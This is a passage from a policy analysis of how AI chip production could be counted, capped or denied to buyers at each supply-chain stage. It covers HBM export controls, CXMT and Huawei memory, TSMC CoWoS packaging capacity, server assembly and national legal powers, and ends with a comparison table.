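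The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the controls on HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. At four stacks each, that would be enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's 910Bs. The newer 910C combines two 910B dies and presumably needs eight stacks, so the same shipment would be enough for 875,000 of them. That is two to four years of output at the rate most analysts estimate for 2025.

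That is hard to reconcile with reports that a shortage of HBM held Huawei back in 2025. Other Chinese designers may have bought much of the memory, or Huawei may have saved some for later. In either case, giving four weeks' notice was a serious mistake if the aim was denial.

The controls seem to have worked after the deadline. The share of HBM that Epoch AI couldn't attribute to the four American designers fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025. That share includes unsold stock and estimation errors as well as Chinese purchases, but given the timing, a fall in Chinese purchases probably explains most of the change.

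The controls did not limit total HBM sales for long. Quarterly sales worldwide fell from about $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then reached $11.2 billion by the fourth. American chip designers bought the HBM that China no longer could. Nvidia's purchases nearly tripled over the year, to about $24 billion.

The rule also didn't produce a public count. It created a licence exception for some shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024) gave exporters a code for it in customs filings. American officials can add up the filings that use the code, but the total wouldn't show how many stacks SK Hynix sold to a packaging plant in Taiwan. Epoch AI measures the HBM market in dollars partly because the available market totals are in dollars.

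### Memory made in China

China's main hope for its own HBM is the memory maker CXMT. In August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the B200 and B300, and several Chinese chip designers were testing it (Reuters, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). By late October it planned to start regular production even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa estimates that 20 to 30% were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and expects production to start within two months (*CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026).

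A company that throws away three-quarters of its output can still be useful to a government that cares little about cost, though it needs far more wafers and machines to make the same number of stacks. CXMT's poor yield therefore helps denial only temporarily.

The yield matters for counting too. If inspectors knew how many memory chips CXMT had started making but not whether 20% or 30% of them worked, their high estimate of its output would be 50% higher than their low one. To narrow that range, they would have to count finished stacks inside the plant, which only the Chinese government could allow.

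Huawei's HBM is a more immediate gap in any count. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, but that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The memory might come from old stock, smugglers or a Chinese plant that hasn't announced its production. Inspectors at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss it if it came from a Chinese plant, and would be too late to count any that Samsung shipped in 2024.

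### Packaging and testing

Logic dies become an accelerator when they are joined to memory during packaging, and a final test shows whether the accelerator works. From then on, an inspector can count accelerators directly, without knowing the logic plant's yield or how many dies and memory stacks each model contains.

TSMC packages most of the world's leading accelerators with its CoWoS process. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used about 87% of its CoWoS capacity in 2025. That figure covers only CoWoS, while "advanced packaging" can also include methods used for phones. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple are the dominant users of TSMC's advanced production and packaging combined.

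TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging is growing fast, from about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025. The company planned to reach 110,000 by the end of 2026 but will exceed 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays Taiwan's DIGITIMES. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (July 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts monthly capacity at 260,000 by 2028.

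These are estimates from suppliers and analysts, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's model assumes 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, well below the newer figure.

Even an exact count of packaging wafers would be a poor substitute for counting packages, because the number of packages on a wafer depends on their size. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC would process 1.56 million a year. If each wafer holds 30 packages the size of an H100 or 15 the size of a B200 (round numbers for illustration), a year's wafers could become 47 million accelerators of the smaller size or 23 million of the larger, given enough dies and memory.

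The mix may also include more processors that aren't accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors to run AI agents will increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If those are general-purpose server processors, fewer of the wafers will carry AI chips. Counting finished packages by model avoids both problems.

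Packaging produces little scrap, so a plant could hide few accelerators by reporting them as rejects. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen 2026) reports a yield above 98%. At exactly 98%, a plant that finished 10 million good accelerators would reject about 204,000. Inspectors would have to check those rejects, but a much larger number would look suspicious. Manufacturers have a strong reason to avoid waste, since a failed package wastes its memory, and memory was 63% of the cost of an accelerator's components by late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

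The high yield also lets inspectors check the packaging plant's records against its suppliers'. Ten million good B200s need about 20.4 million logic dies and 81.6 million memory stacks, including losses. A count with a 2% error can reliably detect another 658,000 chips, which would need about 1.3 million more dies and 5.4 million more stacks. To hide them, somebody would have to falsify the records of the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging plant consistently. That is easiest where one company does two of these jobs, as TSMC does with its foundry and packaging, so the Korean memory makers' records would be a valuable independent check.

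If inspectors knew exactly how many HBM stacks had entered the packaging line, and the packaging yield to within a standard error of one percentage point, they could reliably detect about 330,000 hidden accelerators in 10 million. They would also need to know how much memory was in storage. Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM in January 2026, roughly 6% of what it had used in 2025. Ignoring that stock could produce an error as large as the cheating inspectors were looking for.

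Governments would have to agree on when an accelerator counts as made. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so if output grows 2.5-fold a year, about 15% more accelerators will enter packaging in a calendar year than will be sold. Two honest governments that counted at different points would each think the other was cheating. The date of the final test seems the best choice, because no one knows until then that the accelerator works.

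A cap is also simplest here, because it can apply to accelerators themselves and count each one according to its speed. There is some evidence that a packaging shortage can act like a cap. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four American designers used 98 to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, and the shortage limited their production.

The packaging shortage didn't last, because TSMC raised its monthly packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers to 66,000 in a year. The speed of such expansion is the main weakness of enforcing a cap at the packaging stage. Equipment for a packaging line takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while TSMC's first logic plant in Arizona took more than three years to reach volume production. A government that had large stocks of logic dies and HBM when it left an agreement could probably build the missing packaging lines before others had agreed on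 a response. A packaging cap would be safer if inspectors also watched for these stockpiles.

Packaging is also becoming less concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten saw no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield, and that is still broadly right. But TSMC's customers can't get all the capacity they want. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the big cloud companies are turning to Amkor and UMC. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes expansion at outside packaging companies and competition from Intel's own process. Inspectors who covered only TSMC in 2026 would already miss some accelerators, besides Huawei accelerators packaged in China, and would miss more each year.

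For denial, the packaging company is in much the same position as the foundry. It knows which designer placed the order and can examine the product, so American rules let approved packaging companies vouch for a chip's size. But it doesn't normally know which data centre the accelerator is going to.

### Server assembly and the final buyer

Server makers are closer to the buyer. A large cloud company often orders directly from an assembler such as Foxconn or Quanta and agrees with it on the networking, cooling and delivery date. Nvidia's larger systems put 72 accelerators into a single liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a tonne, so whoever delivers one needs to know which building it is going to and whether the floor and plumbing there are ready.

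Ordinary servers with eight accelerators are easier to resell. Knowing the customer's name doesn't help much if the customer is a front. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, enough to fill 300 eight-chip servers. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

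CNAS notes that anyone can set up such a company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. The assembler in a case like this would have known only the reseller. So although server makers are better placed than foundries or memory makers to identify buyers, they can't do it alone.

Server plants are badly placed to produce a world total. Every AI server contains accelerators, so inspectors could easily tell these from phone chips. But many companies in many countries assemble servers, and new ones can enter the business without a chip plant. If inspectors covered the companies that built 95% of AI servers, they could still miss 500,000 of 10 million accelerators.

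Inspectors at server plants might also count some accelerators twice, because Nvidia sells many of them already mounted on boards of eight, which one company assembles and another builds into servers. The inspectors could use serial numbers to find the duplicates, but they would need to get those numbers from the packaging plant, where a count would already have given them the total.

A buyer could easily avoid a cap on each assembler by taking its accelerators to a different company. Denial is less vulnerable to this, because a government can forbid every assembler to supply a particular customer, and each refusal is useful even if another company breaks the rule.

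Designers have records of their sales and data centre operators have records of where the accelerators are, but neither is a complete count of production. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. It had also written down $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States restricted their export in April 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that this was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. A count of sales would have missed about 1.3 million accelerators that a count at the packaging plant would have included.

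### What the law allows each government to do

All six governments with important plants or suppliers can restrict exports of chips or chipmaking equipment, but their powers differ. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that the United States has the broadest powers. The United States can control goods by type, buyer, purpose and destination, bar Americans from helping with certain work abroad, and claim authority over foreign products made with American technology.

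None of its allies has an equivalent of that last power. An article of EU law on public security lets the Netherlands require licences for goods outside the international control lists, and the Dutch government used it for chipmaking machines in 2023. Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of equipment. CSIS notes that the Dutch and Japanese controls don't forbid their citizens to help advanced plants in China.

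South Korea has a separate law to protect industrial technology, which it has often used to stop companies from transferring know-how to China. But the United States applied its own law to Korean HBM without waiting for a Korean licensing decision, and left open an exemption if South Korea adopted similar controls.

Among the other chipmaking governments, Taiwan comes closest to the American approach. It has long limited what its companies and engineers can do for China's chip industry. In June 2025 it also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive strategic goods.

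China has caught up quickly in its legal powers. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and CSIS finds that Beijing can now apply controls to particular countries and to goods outside China. But China makes few AI chips or machines that anyone else depends on, although it can withhold rare earths.

All this concerns exports. The power to refuse a licence to sell accelerators to China doesn't include the power to limit how many TSMC makes in total. CSIS's comparison doesn't cover limits on domestic output, and the precedents elsewhere are mixed.

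China has the clearest record of capping production. It has set yearly quotas for mining and refining rare earths since the 2000s, and could probably impose a quota on the chipmaker SMIC without much legal trouble. But illegal mines have often produced rare earths beyond the quotas, and no foreign inspectors check compliance.

The United States stopped civilian car production in 1942 so that factories could make weapons. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. No one has tested whether it covers a peacetime limit on AI chips, and companies would challenge that use. A specific law, like the one Congress passed for CFCs, would be safer. But most American accelerators are made in Taiwan, where a domestic production law wouldn't apply.

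In September 2025, the Netherlands used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. But that law is meant to keep essential goods available, which is close to the opposite of a cap. Japan restrained its memory makers in 1987 through informal guidance. South Korea and Taiwan would probably each need a new law to impose a lasting cap, though both governments have influence over their chipmakers. Taiwan's government is TSMC's largest shareholder, with about 6%.

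Taiwan could refuse export licences for accelerators once yearly exports reached a limit. Because it exports nearly all the accelerators it packages, this would restrict supply almost as much as a production cap. But Taiwan's controls are designed to stop particular buyers and uses, and refusing a harmless American order because the quota had run out would be a very different use of them. TSMC could also keep making accelerators and store them, which would leave Taiwan with a large stock if the agreement collapsed.

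The same shortcut wouldn't work for the US government. American export rules don't restrict sales to American buyers in the United States, so even a strict worldwide limit on exports wouldn't cover the largest market.

A verified cap would also need the legal power to let foreign inspectors into private plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. In 1998 Congress passed a law that allows the treaty's inspectors to enter private American chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have also joined the convention, so they have some experience of admitting inspectors to commercial sites. Taiwan, which has the most important packaging plants, has not been able to join.

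### The stages compared

In the table, "strong" means a stage could perform the function well with the necessary access and legal authority. An asterisk marks a rating that is the author's inference. The other ratings are based on what governments have already done or on a named source's findings.

| Stage | Counting | Capping | Denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Weak*: one design can produce any number of chips | Weak*: plants can keep using finished designs | Fair*: a few American suppliers, but people can copy software |
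| Lithography machines | Weak*: machines are easy to count, but also print phone chips | Weak*: existing machines could far exceed a likely cap | Strong: one EUV supplier, and China has no EUV machines |
| Photoresist and similar materials | Weak*: AI and phone chips use the same materials | Weak*: a limit would affect all advanced chips | Fair*: few suppliers, but South Korea found other sources in 2019 |
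| Logic dies | Fair*: the foundry knows each product, but dies per accelerator vary | Fair*: few plants, but they can switch from phones to AI | Fair: works against known designers, but Huawei used a front company |
| HBM | Fair*: nearly all goes into AI, but memory per accelerator varies | Fair*: three main suppliers, but designers can use less memory | Strong: Chinese purchases apparently fell sharply in 2025, after stockpiling |
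| Packaging and testing | Strong*: inspectors can count complete accelerators at few plants | Strong*: the limit applies to accelerators, but new lines are quick to build | Fair*: the company knows the designer but seldom the user |
| Server assembly | Fair*: accelerators are easy to recognise, but there are many assemblers | Weak*: buyers can move to another assembler | Fair: assemblers often know the customer and site, but shell companies can resell |
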